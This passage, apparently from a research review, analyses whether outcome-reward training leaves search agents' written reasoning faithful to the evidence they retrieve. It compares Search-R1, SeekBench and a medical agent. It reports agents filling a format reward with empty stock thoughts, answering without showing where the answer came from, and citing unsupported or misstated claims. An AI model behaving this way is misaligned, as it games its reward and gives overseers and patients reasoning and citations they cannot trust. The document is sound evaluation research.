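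The other two measures have no such check, and the automatic methods disagree about the thought-to-answer link. On Natural Questions, 80.8% of Search-R1's answers pass the text check but only 58.3% pass the entailment model. The paper prefers the text check because the entailment model often rejects short answers that fit the thought before them. Because the scores depend so much on the method, comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute scores.

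### Scores for Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA

The paper scored the published versions of three families of agents: Search-R1, ReSearch, and DeSA, another search agent trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives the Natural Questions score, then the HotpotQA score.

| Agent | EM | Thought to query | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B base | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
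| ReSearch, 7B base | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| ReSearch, 7B instruction-tuned | 0.415 / 0.435 | 0.808 / 0.715 | 0.692 / 0.567 | 0.742 / 0.846 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |
| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 / 0.352 | 0.705 / 0.361 | 0.182 / 0.081 | 0.452 / 0.688 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly run searches that match the needs stated in their thoughts, but they do worse at using what they find. On HotpotQA, the judge failed more than 40% of the thoughts that these agents wrote after reading search results. The smaller scoring model's results for Search-R1 on all seven test sets are consistent with this. Search-R1's evidence-to-thought score averages 0.734 on the three single-hop sets and 0.514 on the four multi-hop sets, where an agent needs to build more on what it has read.

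The 7-billion-parameter DeSA agent is almost as accurate as Search-R1, but its thoughts use the retrieved evidence far less often. *Beyond Correctness* treats DeSA as another agent trained with outcome rewards. That is doubtful, because DeSA's own paper is titled *Beyond Outcome Reward* and describes a method that trains search and answering separately. DeSA shows that an accurate agent can score badly on faithfulness, but it may not show anything about pure outcome rewards.

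### Equal accuracy with unequal faithfulness

The most informative comparison is between two versions of Search-R1 trained with PPO from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. One received only the exact-match reward, while the other also received the format reward from Jin and colleagues' follow-up study. The table gives averages over the seven test sets.

| Measure | Exact-match reward only | With format reward |
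|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| Thought to query | 0.846 | 0.764 |
| Evidence to thought | 0.608 | 0.363 |
| Thought to answer | 0.808 | 0.150 |

The two agents are about equally accurate, but one writes thoughts that use the evidence much more often. The smaller judge model produced these evidence-to-thought scores, but the gap was even larger when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, both on Natural Questions (0.685 against 0.241) and on HotpotQA (0.564 against 0.236). The difference is therefore unlikely to result from the choice of judge.

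The less faithful agent often doesn't mention a passage after reading it, and it tends to keep searching until it reaches the search limit and has to answer. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, it wrote after a search that it needed to find the first winner's name. In its last reasoning step, it still wrote that it needed to find out who won, but it then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen", which is correct.

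This behaviour fits the indifference argument. To earn the format reward, the agent must write a thought before every search and every answer, but the thought can contain anything, so a stock sentence is enough. The agent met the requirement with almost empty thoughts and lost no accuracy.

The comparison shows less clearly whether the agent used the evidence. A language model can use a passage in its answer without first writing about it, as models do in standard retrieval. The name Röntgen may have come from the search results or from memory, and the trace looks the same either way. A low faithfulness score therefore shows that the written reasoning is a poor guide to how the agent reached its answer, which is a serious fault for anyone who wants to check the agent's work. It doesn't prove that the agent ignored what it read.

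The comparison shows that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more faithful, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made either agent less faithful, because *Beyond Correctness* only scores agents that had already been through reinforcement learning. Search-R1's average of 0.608 could be a fall from 0.8 or a rise from 0.3. The paper suggests the opposite effect for queries, that the exact-match reward taught Search-R1 to search for what its thoughts call for. This claim also lacks a baseline, since the untrained model may already have done so.

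Guo and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on final answers used answer-supporting evidence 21.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for an agent whose reward covered the use of evidence as well. They give no baseline figure for the model before training.

### A before-and-after test in medicine

Chen, Zhang and Cai measured the same agent before and after outcome-only training. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. Before it answers, it must write a short evidence summary in which every claim cites a numbered search result. They first trained the model to imitate 38,000 traces from stronger models, then trained it with GRPO on 12,000 other questions, rewarding only correct answers.

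Chen, Zhang and Cai measured accuracy on four sets of medical questions and judged the evidence summaries for a sample of 800 questions. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that GPT-5.5 classified as citing either nothing or only results that don't support them. Evidence completeness is an F1 score for the overlap between the agent's claims and the claims physicians thought a good summary should contain. They repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model.

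| Model | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after imitation | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| 7B, after outcome-only training | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 14B, after imitation | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14B, after outcome-only training | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |

Accuracy rose by four to five points in both models, while the fabrication rate roughly doubled. The 7-billion-parameter results are averages over three training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In another run, the reward also covered the relevance of search results and the number of searches, but still not whether claims were supported. The fabrication rate in that run reached 28.5%.

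GPT-5.5 rated the agent's responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Outcome-only training raised internal consistency from 3.42 to 4.20 and relevance from 3.55 to 3.85, but lowered factual support from 3.25 to 2.82. The average of all five ratings rose, so the average alone doesn't show the loss of support. In a separate test on 1,000 patient consultations, the accuracy rating rose by 9.5 points out of 100, while the safety rating hardly changed.

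"Fabrication" is a strong word for this measure, which counts a true claim as fabricated if it lacks a citation. In one published trace, the patient has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years earlier. The outcome-trained agent correctly recommends metformin and empagliflozin. Its summary makes three claims, and the measure counts the second and third as fabricated because only the first cites a search result. The second is that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The third is about kidney function, and Chen, Zhang and Cai identify no error in it.

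They don't report how much of the increase comes from missing citations. The models they tested cited sources for 72% to 98% of their claims, so one model left 28% uncited. If that was the outcome-trained agent, missing citations would account for most of its 31.8%. Readers still couldn't check those claims, but the agent would be omitting citations more often than misrepresenting sources.

Physicians checked 300 of the cited claims and agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on 91.3%. When they disagreed, GPT-5.5 was usually stricter, rejecting claims that needed one small medical inference. All the claims came from the outcome-trained agent and another agent trained with a faithfulness reward. The physicians confirmed that the judge is reasonable and that the outcome-trained agent makes many unsupported claims. They didn't check claims from the model before outcome-only training, so the estimated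 size of the increase relies on GPT-5.5 alone.

### Whether the starting model explains the decline

A decline was more likely because the starting model had already been trained to support its claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai first trained it to imitate traces that had a correct answer and an average score above 0.65 from an entailment model, which checked the claims against the search results. The reward used afterwards did not reinforce this support, so some of the decline could be the model returning to its earlier behaviour. Search-R1 and ReSearch had no such imitation stage, so the result may not apply to them.

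The filter doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given search results by standard retrieval and told to cite them, had a fabrication rate of 17.7% and an evidence completeness of 62.5. Those scores are close to the filtered starting model's 16.5% and 65.1, and clearly better than the outcome-trained agent's. If the untrained model is a fair baseline, outcome-only training did more than undo the filter's effect.

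The baseline is imperfect because the untrained model received up to 15 passages at once and didn't have to search for them. An agent that writes its own queries may find less to cite. The published Search-R1 agent, which runs its own searches, had a fabrication rate of 25.2% in the same test, but it had trained on general questions and had never seen this citation format. A better baseline would be an untrained model working in the same search loop as the trained agent, but the test didn't include one.

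### Swapping the evidence

A fabrication rate, like a faithfulness score, depends on what the agent writes. Chen, Zhang and Cai also tested whether search results affect the agent's answers. In one test they replaced the results with ones retrieved for unrelated questions, and in another with a message that the search had found nothing.

| Search results | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after outcome-only training |
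|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| From unrelated questions | 61.3% | 69.4% |
| None | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The outcome-trained agent depends less on its search results than the starting model does. It loses 5.2 points when the results are irrelevant, compared with 8.4 for the starting model, and 6.8 points when there are none, compared with 11.8. This suggests that it relies more on memory. The smaller loss from irrelevant results could also mean that the agent is better at noticing when results don't help, but that wouldn't explain the smaller loss when there are no results.

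Training raised the agent's accuracy by 9.9 points when it had no search results, twice the gain when it had normal results. The agent apparently became much better at answering these questions unaided, either by recalling medical facts more reliably or by handling the test format better. This suggests that better use of search results contributed little, if anything, to the rise in accuracy.

The losses are approximate because the accuracies in the top row, measured with normal search results, seem to come from the full question sets. Chen, Zhang and Cai describe the test as using the sample of 800 questions, but these accuracies match the averages for the full sets to two decimal places, and a score of 69.64% isn't possible with 800 questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two models in the bottom row, and that comparison is the strongest evidence that the agent learned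 to do without its search results.

The type of question probably matters too. Three of the four sets are multiple choice, and the fourth asks for yes, no or maybe. A model with some medical knowledge can often pick the right option without looking anything up, so in the simple model, a is high and searching adds little. For obscure names and dates, a is close to zero and an outcome reward should favour using the search results. The medical result is therefore good evidence about questions that a model can often answer from memory, but weaker evidence about questions it can't answer without searching.

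### Declines outside medicine

*Chaining the Evidence* reports a similar before-and-after comparison for web search. Its 30-billion-parameter agent first learned from 832 traces from a stronger model, and the paper does not describe filtering them for faithfulness. After outcome-only training with GRPO, the agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for web-browsing agents, rose from 12.2% to 16.0% with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the same as in training. With twice that limit, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.9%, though results on three other test sets were mixed.

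The paper also examined the final responses to BrowseComp questions that all the compared agents had answered correctly. Each question combines several clues, which the paper breaks down into about ten facts that a complete solution should establish.

| Average per question | Before outcome-only training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Facts that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 |
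| Supported facts that connect to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Both agents got all of these questions right, so wrong answers can't account for the decline. Published traces suggest that the trained agent often finds an answer that fits the last few clues and doesn't check the others. Unlike an agent answering from memory, it does search, but it stops once it has a likely answer. The limit on text favors stopping early. However, the differences are modest, and the count covers only what the agent wrote in its final response, so an agent that checked a clue without mentioning it there would lose credit.

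Guo and colleagues followed an agent as it was trained with a method called IGPO. They used a language model to classify traces by whether the support for the answer came from memory or from the search results. The share of traces that relied on memory grew as training went on, even among those with correct answers. IGPO rewards each step that makes the correct answer more probable, as well as the correct answer itself, so this isn't a test of a pure outcome reward. But it suggests that rewarding intermediate steps doesn't necessarily prevent growing reliance on memory if the reward for each step still depends only on the answer.

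One result in *Chaining the Evidence* counts against this view. The agents also wrote long research reports, which a language model graded for qualities such as comprehensiveness and insight. Outcome-only training raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's overall grade from 37.5 to 39.3 and its comprehensiveness grade from 34.3 to 36.1, although the training questions all had short answers. This agent cited fewer pages when it gave short answers, but it had apparently not lost the ability to gather material for a full report.

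## The view that training improves some skills and weakens others

A third group of researchers treats searching, reading, planning and knowing when to stop as separate skills. They argue that an outcome reward can strengthen one of these while another gets worse, so a single judgment about "reasoning" combines gains and losses. The agent in *Chaining the Evidence* fits this view, since it got worse at citing pages but better at writing long reports.

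Shao and colleagues make the main case for this view with SeekBench, a set of annotated traces and scoring rules. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents more accurate and less prone to answer without good evidence, but also makes their reasoning less grounded in the passages they retrieve. Song (2026) also scores agents with several separate measures in *Demystifying Deep Search*.

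### The design of SeekBench

Shao and colleagues read traces and noted what each step did. A thought might summarise a passage, identify a gap in the agent's knowledge or set out a plan, and a query might improve on the previous one or repeat it. They drew up 12 candidate labels from these notes. Three expert annotators independently labelled 190 traces, with more than 1,800 steps, over three rounds. The team dropped or merged labels that had poor agreement between annotators, leaving eight. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.811 on the final labels.

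The 190 traces are too few to compare six systems on seven test sets, since each combination would average fewer than five. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini label another 28,493 traces. These contain 283,950 steps, about ten per trace, counting searches, results and answers as well as thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts (kappa 0.731) more than GPT-4.1 did (0.693) but less than GPT-5 did (0.754).

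Four of the six systems are agents trained by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch, ASearcher and DeepResearcher. The other two are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, one prompted with worked examples and one without. The table gives their F1 scores on the test questions as percentages. The team had filtered out questions that were ambiguous or that agents could answer from memory.

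| System | Trained for search | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Yes | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | 39.3 |
| ReSearch | Yes | 38.3 |
| Untrained model, with examples | No | 36.0 |
| DeepResearcher | Yes | 36.0 |
| Untrained model, without examples | No | 33.5 |

The benefit of training looks much smaller here than in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where Search-R1 beat the better of two prompted search methods by 19 points of exact match. Here it beats the untrained model by 5.8 points of F1, or by 3.3 when the untrained model sees worked examples. F1 gives partial credit, which probably helps the untrained model, and the filtering may also have changed the gap.

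Shao and colleagues call SeekBench a benchmark in their September 2025 preprint and an evaluation framework in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Both versions describe the same 190 traces and single out Search-R1's skill at synthesising evidence. The scores for individual agents quoted here come from the preprint.

### Rating the evidence

All of SeekBench's measures depend on the evidence state, a rating of what each search returned. The judge model sees a query and the passages it produced, and answers two yes-or-no questions. One is whether the passages are sufficient, meaning that they seem to contain the answer to the query. The other is whether they are clear, meaning that they concern one subject and are not vague. The evidence state is the number of yeses:

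E = clarity + sufficiency

A state of 0 is poor evidence, 1 is partial and 2 is good.

"Partial" can mean that the passages are sufficient but unclear, as when they contain the answer but mix up two films with the same title, or that they are clear but insufficient, as when they plainly deal with the wrong subject. The ReSearch agent looked for the politician Martín Ramírez Pech and found only a different Martín Ramírez. That result would probably have earned a 1, although it was useless.

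A more serious weakness is that the judge compares the passages with the query and isn't given the original question. In the perfume example, a search for the singer behind "Curious" that returns a page naming Britney Spears earns a 2, although the agent still hasn't found where she was born. A badly chosen query also earns a 2 if the results answer it clearly. So on a multi-hop question, good evidence may mean only that one step is complete.

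The rating still helps predict whether an answer is correct. Shao and colleagues found that trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. Even the higher rate is low, which fits the weakness just described, though strict scoring and misreading must also contribute.

### The Reasoning Quality Index

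The Reasoning Quality Index (RQI) measures groundedness. The judge picks out the factual claims in each thought and looks for exact or almost word-for-word support in the passages. A thought counts as grounded only if every claim has such support. Repeating something from the question isn't enough, and claims about dates, numbers or superlatives such as "first" need explicit support.

The index for trace i is the share of its thoughts that are grounded:

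RQIᵢ = grounded thoughts in trace i / all thoughts in trace i

An agent's score is the mean of RQIᵢ over its traces, so a trace with two thoughts counts as much as a trace with six.

A low score could come from bad searches or from poor use of good results. To separate these, Shao and colleagues break the index down by evidence state:

RQIᵢ = p₀g₀ + p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of thoughts that go with poor, partial and good evidence, and g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the shares of each group that are grounded. Suppose 50% of an agent's thoughts go with poor evidence, 30% with partial and 20% with good, and that 8%, 50% and 60% of these groups are grounded, respectively. The index is then 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.31. Better searching would raise it by moving thoughts out of the poor group, and better reading would do so by increasing g₁ and g₂.

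The index can also cover one type of thought at a time. In synthesis, the agent draws a conclusion from search results; in planning, it decides what to do next; and in state assessment, it assesses what it knows and what it lacks.

Even a perfect agent would score below 1, because an agent normally writes its first thought before it has searched, when there are no passages to support it. If the agent searches once and then answers, its trace has two thoughts, so the index can't exceed 0.5. With two searches, the limit is 0.67. Agents that search more often have a higher limit, however well they reason.

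### Groundedness by agent, evidence and type of thought

The untrained model, given worked examples, scored 0.27, higher than all four trained agents. Search-R1 scored 0.08. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning does not develop grounded reasoning, even though it raises accuracy.

The breakdown by evidence state shows where the systems differ.

| System | Thoughts grounded, partial evidence | Thoughts grounded, good evidence |
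|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, with or without examples | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ASearcher | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ReSearch and DeepResearcher | 0.47–0.51 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Search-R1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With partial evidence, the thoughts of three trained agents, ASearcher, ReSearch and DeepResearcher, are about as well grounded as the untrained model's. When the evidence improves, the untrained model's thoughts become clearly better grounded, ASearcher's improve a little, and those of ReSearch and DeepResearcher hardly change. Search-R1 scores far below the rest in both columns.

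With poor evidence, most of the systems score between 0.07 and 0.09. Shao and colleagues interpret these low scores as a sign that the agents rarely invent facts when they lack useful evidence. The scores can't show that, because a thought counts as ungrounded whether it contains an invented fact or no facts at all, so an agent that made up a claim in every thought would also score close to zero.

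Scores vary as much between types of thought as between agents. Synthesis scores are the highest, at 0.63 for Search-R1 and 0.56 for ASearcher. Planning scores are the lowest, with every system below 0.2. The untrained model with examples leads on state assessment with 0.28. Search-R1 has one of the best synthesis scores but the worst overall index. Good evidence barely helps its planning, which then scores 0.15, or its state assessment, which scores 0.12.

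Shao and colleagues regard Search-R1 as a specialist that reports retrieved evidence accurately but plans badly and is poor at identifying what information it still needs. They tested its strength by having agents write answers from evidence that other agents had gathered. Among the trained agents, Search-R1 improved those answers the most on average.

### Recovery from poor search results

Searches often fail at first, and a good agent should notice this and try something else. SeekBench measures this with the Evidence Recovery Function, or ERF. The recovery turn of a trace is the first turn at which the agent either has good evidence or gives a correct answer, and

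ERF(t) = share of traces whose recovery turn is t or earlier.

If 40 of 100 traces reach good evidence with their first search and another 15 with their second, ERF(1) is 0.40 and ERF(2) is 0.55.

ASearcher, the most accurate agent, had the best recovery curve, and DeepResearcher, the least accurate of the trained agents, had the worst. Shao and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on teaching agents to adapt their searches. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this skill, since both agents were trained with it, so the difference must come from something more specific in how their developers trained them.

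However, the name "recovery" is somewhat misleading. In the example, most of the score comes from the 40 traces that succeeded immediately and so had nothing to recover from. An agent that writes better first queries will have a higher curve even if it never corrects a failed query.

Counting correct answers causes a different problem, because an agent whose searches all fail still counts as having recovered if it then answers correctly from memory. The formula defines correctness as a property of the whole trace, so taken literally it would place that recovery at the first turn. Elsewhere Shao and colleagues say the curves show only the chance of reaching good evidence, so the published curves may leave correct answers out. If the curves do include correct answers, accurate agents have a built-in advantage, and the match between ASearcher's accuracy and its recovery is less informative than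 it looks.

Shao and colleagues also compared how long traces stayed without good evidence after different kinds of query. A refined query changes the previous one in light of new information, a follow-up query asks a further question, and a repeated query is the same as the one before. Many traces end before finding good evidence, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. At each turn, the method counts only the traces still running without good evidence. Suppose 100 traces lack good evidence. At the next turn, 10 find it and 30 end without it. At the turn after that, 12 of the remaining 60 find it. The estimated share still without good evidence is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

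Agents moved from poor evidence to better evidence fastest after refined and follow-up queries, while repeated queries helped very little. The result for repeated queries is almost guaranteed, because a search engine with a fixed collection returns the same passages for the same query. It matters only because agents do repeat queries, as Search-R1 did when it looked for Louisa Goldman's husband.

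It is also hard to tell whether refined and follow-up queries cause the advantage associated with them. An agent can refine a query only if its earlier searches returned something useful, so such traces were probably closer to good evidence already. A follow-up query changes the standard, because the judge rates the new passages against the new query. An agent that gives up on a hard question and asks an easier one will therefore appear to have recovered. The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that traces that ended early would have gone on to find good evidence at the same rate as those that continued, which is doubtful when agents stop because they are stuck.

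### The "Jack Dee" trace

Shao and colleagues use a ReSearch agent's attempt at the question "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" to show how a right answer can hide bad reasoning. The agent retrieved a passage stating that Jack Dee won the first series of *Celebrity Big Brother*. It then wrote, "I need to clarify which Big Brother series I am referring to", added that it had to find out who won the show, and kept searching, even though the passage had already named the winner. It finally answered "Jack Dee" and got full credit. As in the trace about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a reader could not tell from the agent's thoughts where the answer came from.

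The example is weaker than it looks, though, because either the question contains a mistake or its answer is not Jack Dee. The series he won, in 2001, was on the BBC and Channel 4. Channel 5 first broadcast the programme in 2011, and Paddy Doherty won that series. It was therefore sensible for the agent to ask which series the question meant, and the passage did not settle it. The agent's fault was giving the 2001 winner without resolving the doubt it had raised.

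The trace also shows how the index treats plans. The thoughts that Shao and colleagues quote from it are plans and make no factual claims. Under SeekBench's rules, such thoughts count as ungrounded regardless of what the agent has read.

### How short plans lower the index

Under the judge's instructions, a thought is "Not Grounded" if any of its claims lacks support, or if it "contains only meta/plan text without factual premises". An agent that writes short plans will therefore have a low index, even if it uses evidence well.

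Suppose an agent has just read that Britney Spears is the singer behind "Curious". It might write "Now I need to find out where she was born" or "Britney Spears is the singer behind Curious, so I need to find out where she was born". Both express the same plan and lead to the same query, but only the second counts as grounded. The planning score therefore measures how often an agent restates facts while it plans, not whether the plan is good.

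The table gives an invented example of how much this can matter. Each agent writes only synthesis and planning thoughts, and 2% of its planning thoughts are grounded.

| Invented agent | Share of thoughts that are synthesis | Synthesis thoughts grounded | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| B | 50% | 0.63 | 0.325 |
| C | 50% | 0.45 | 0.235 |

Agent A has the same synthesis score as Search-R1 and the same overall index (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.081). Agent B summarises evidence as accurately as A but more often, and its index is four times as high. Agent C misstates the evidence more often than A, yet its index is almost three times A's.

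The published scores suggest that Search-R1 is an agent of this sort. Its overall index is 0.08 although 63% of its synthesis thoughts are grounded, so synthesis can make up at most about 13% of its thoughts, even if none of the others are grounded. (This is approximate, because the index averages over traces instead of pooling all the thoughts.) When the evidence is good, its overall score of 0.14 lies between its scores for planning and state assessment, so very few of its thoughts can be synthesis, perhaps one in 25. The index is low mainly because Search-R1 seldom summarises what it has read, and the high synthesis score applies to a small part of its output.

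The rule also undermines the finding that planning is weak everywhere. ASearcher and ReSearch score above 0.5 on planning when they have good evidence, but below 0.2 overall. So they can have good evidence for fewer than about 40% of their planning thoughts, which is natural because agents do much of their planning before they have found anything.

State assessment has a similar problem. An agent that correctly identifies a gap, such as "the results don't mention her birthplace", may get no credit, because no passage can support a claim of absence almost word for word. A strict judge could also reject a valid conclusion drawn from two passages because neither states it, and multi-hop questions require this kind of inference.

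The good agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and the experts shows that people and models apply the labels in much the same way. The labels could still measure the wrong thing, so the agreement doesn't resolve the objection. Leaving out thoughts that make no factual claim would remove the bias against short plans and show whether Search-R1 still comes last.

### Differences that remain

Some of SeekBench's findings don't depend on how the index treats plans. One is that Search-R1 seldom writes down what it has learned from a search, which makes its traces hard to check. *Beyond Correctness* found the same in the version of Search-R1 trained with a format reward. If Shao and colleagues tested that version, its low index may be due more to the format reward than to the reward for correct answers.

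The gap between the untrained model and the other three trained agents is better evidence that training weakens a skill. Those agents match the untrained model when the evidence is partial, but score between 9 and 17 points lower when it is good. If they merely wrote more plans, they should score lower with partial evidence too. They may be worse at using good evidence, or they may keep planning further searches when they could already state what they have found, as the ReSearch agent did with Jack Dee. Either would be a real change in behaviour that an outcome reward would do little to prevent.

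It is less certain whether training caused the change. The untrained model in SeekBench is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, but some search agents, including the best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, were trained from the base version, so for them the comparison isn't between the same model before and after training. The model with the best overall index was also shown worked examples, and it may have copied the habit of restating passages from them. The four trained agents also differ in their training questions and methods, so their average is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards. When the evidence is good, the gap between ASearcher and Search-R1 is 41 points, several times the gap between ASearcher and the untrained model.

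The objection about plans mostly doesn't apply to the synthesis scores, because a synthesis thought normally makes a factual claim. Trained agents do fairly well on synthesis, which supports the view that training affects some skills differently from others. But groundedness is a limited test even here, because the judge checks whether a claim matches a passage, not whether the passage helps answer the question. "Martín Ramírez died in 1963" would count as grounded in the ReSearch trace, although it is about the wrong man.

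That kind of error appears to be common. *D2Plan* (2026), a paper on planning for search agents, attributes 63% of existing agents' failures to misjudged search results, where the agent takes irrelevant passages for valid evidence or fails to search again when nothing relevant comes back. It attributes another 29% to badly planned chains of queries, which contain wrong searches or omit necessary ones. SeekBench, by contrast, ranks planning as the weakest skill and synthesis as the strongest. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can summarise a passage accurately without noticing that it is irrelevant.

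## Whether the gain comes from finding evidence or from using it

A search agent's score can rise for three reasons. Its queries may find better evidence, it may read the evidence better, or it may phrase its answers more like the benchmark's. A simple model shows why the score alone can't tell these apart. Let r be the share of questions for which the agent finds the evidence, u the share of those it then answers correctly, and k the share it answers correctly without the evidence. Let f be the share of correct answers whose wording the scoring accepts. Then

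score = f × [ru + (1 − r)k].

With r = 0.6, u = 0.7, k = 0.15 and f = 0.6, the score is 0.288. Raising only r by 0.1 brings the score to 0.321, raising only u by the same amount brings it to 0.324, and raising only f brings it to 0.336. The gains are similar, but the first comes from better searching, the second from better reading, and the third only from a change in how answers are written, such as "Marie Curie" instead of "physicist Marie Curie".

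### Answering from another agent's evidence

One way to separate finding evidence from using it is to have one agent search and another answer. Shao and colleagues did this with the six systems they tested in SeekBench. They gave each of the four trained agents the other systems' complete traces, including thoughts, queries and passages, and asked it for a final answer without further searching.

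Search-R1 gained the most when it answered from the search traces of the untrained model prompted without examples. The untrained model's own answers scored 33.5 F1, and Search-R1's answers from the same evidence scored 3.5 points higher. Search-R1 scores 39.3 when it does its own searching, so changing only the answering model closed about 60% of the gap between the two models. The figures for the other trained agents are very different.

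| Agent that answers | F1 from the untrained model's evidence | F1 from its own evidence | Share of its lead over the untrained model that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 35.7 | 36.0 | 90% |
| ReSearch | 36.5 | 38.3 | 62% |
| Search-R1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 60% |
| ASearcher | 34.4 | 39.8 | 15% |

DeepResearcher's small lead over the untrained model comes almost entirely from its answers, while ASearcher's comes mostly from its searches. This fits the recovery curves, on which ASearcher did best and DeepResearcher worst. So the source of the gain from reinforcement learning varies, even among four agents of the same size.

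The trained agents differ from one another mainly in the evidence they find. The results form a grid of four answering agents and six sources of evidence, if each agent's ordinary score counts as its score on its own evidence. The average score across the answering agents ranges from 35.9 with the untrained model's evidence to 39.8 with ASearcher's. The average across the sources of evidence varies less, from 37.4 when ASearcher answers to 38.2 when Search-R1 does. The score with ASearcher's evidence is between 39.7 and 40.0 whichever agent answers.

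Copying could also explain that last result. The answering agent sees the searching agent's thoughts as well as its passages, and the last thought often contains a conclusion. An answering agent that simply copied this conclusion would score about the same as the searching agent. A cleaner experiment would give the answering agent only the passages.

The 60% figure has other weaknesses. A model that answers from a finished trace considers the question a second time, which might help even if the untrained model did it, but Shao and colleagues didn't have any system answer again from its own trace. They also didn't test the untrained model on Search-R1's evidence, which would show whether better evidence helps a weaker reader as much. Finally, F1 penalises extra words, so some of the 3.5 points could come from Search-R1 giving only the name where the untrained model wrote a sentence.

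Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model's traces led to the largest improvements, an average of 2.4 points across the four answering agents. They conclude that scoring only accuracy may underestimate the untrained model's reasoning abilities and overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't support the claim about reasoning abilities, because the improvement came from replacing the untrained model at the stage where it had to reason from the evidence to an answer. If anything, this suggests that the untrained model is weak at that stage.

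Elsewhere they suggest that the untrained model may collect good evidence but struggle to synthesise it. This is more accurate, but it overstates the quality of the evidence. The untrained model's traces had the most room to improve because they started with the lowest score, yet even after improving, their average tied with DeepResearcher's for the lowest of the six sources. The untrained model finds more evidence than is reflected in its own answers, though still less than Search-R1, ReSearch or ASearcher.

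The claim that Search-R1 is the best synthesiser also depends on which traces are compared. Search-R1 improved other systems' answers by an average of 1.27 points and ReSearch improved them by 0.99, but the two averages cover different sets of traces because no agent answered from its own. On the two sets of traces from untrained systems, which all four agents received, ReSearch produced a slightly larger gain than Search-R1 (2.4 points against 2.3).

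### Training only the searcher

*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two skills more cleanly by training a searcher and leaving the answering model unchanged. The searcher starts with the passages retrieved by using the question as the search query. It then writes further queries, selects the useful passages from each set of results and decides when to stop. The answering model sees the question and the selected passages.

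The searcher's reward, Gain Beyond RAG, is the improvement over standard retrieval:

reward = accuracy with the searcher's passages − accuracy with the passages from a single search.

Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher only on questions that the answering model got wrong after standard retrieval. The second term of the reward, the model's score with standard retrieval, is therefore always zero, and the searcher earns a reward when the model answers correctly using its passages. This is still an outcome reward, but the searcher can't earn it by answering from memory or by learning the benchmark's phrasing, because it doesn't write the answer.

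The s3 paper compares s3 with other systems using both exact match and a more lenient measure of accuracy. An answer passes the lenient test if it contains a reference answer or if a language model judges that it does. The paper also tests the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the passages that Search-R1 found. The table gives averages over six of the seven usual test sets, leaving out Bamboogle.

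| Who searches | Who answers | Lenient accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Untrained model | 31.3% | 10.6% |
| Nobody | Model after reinforcement learning without search | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| One search with the question | Untrained model | 48.5% | 13.9% |
| Search-R1 | Untrained model | 54.0% | 17.3% |
| Search-R1 | Search-R1 | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| s3 | Untrained model | 56.1% | 17.7% |

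Search-R1's better searching raises the score by 5.5 points on the lenient measure, and having Search-R1 write the answers as well lowers it by 1.3. On exact match, the searching adds 3.4 points and the answer writing adds 26.3. Both measures score the same answers, so nearly all of those 26.3 points must come from wording. Training taught Search-R1 to find better evidence and give short answers, but these results show no sign that it learned to read the evidence better.

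The first two rows bear on the earlier question of why reinforcement learning helps even without a search engine. Training raised exact match by 16.7 points but lenient accuracy by only 0.1, so the model apparently learned almost nothing except how to phrase its answers. Scores on individual test sets varied more, rising 5.1 points on TriviaQA and falling 6.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so training may have improved recall of some facts.

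The lenient measure is also biased, because a long answer that mentions several candidates can pass if one of them is right. The untrained model writes longer answers than Search-R1, so its 1.3-point advantage as a reader is too small to show that training made reading worse.

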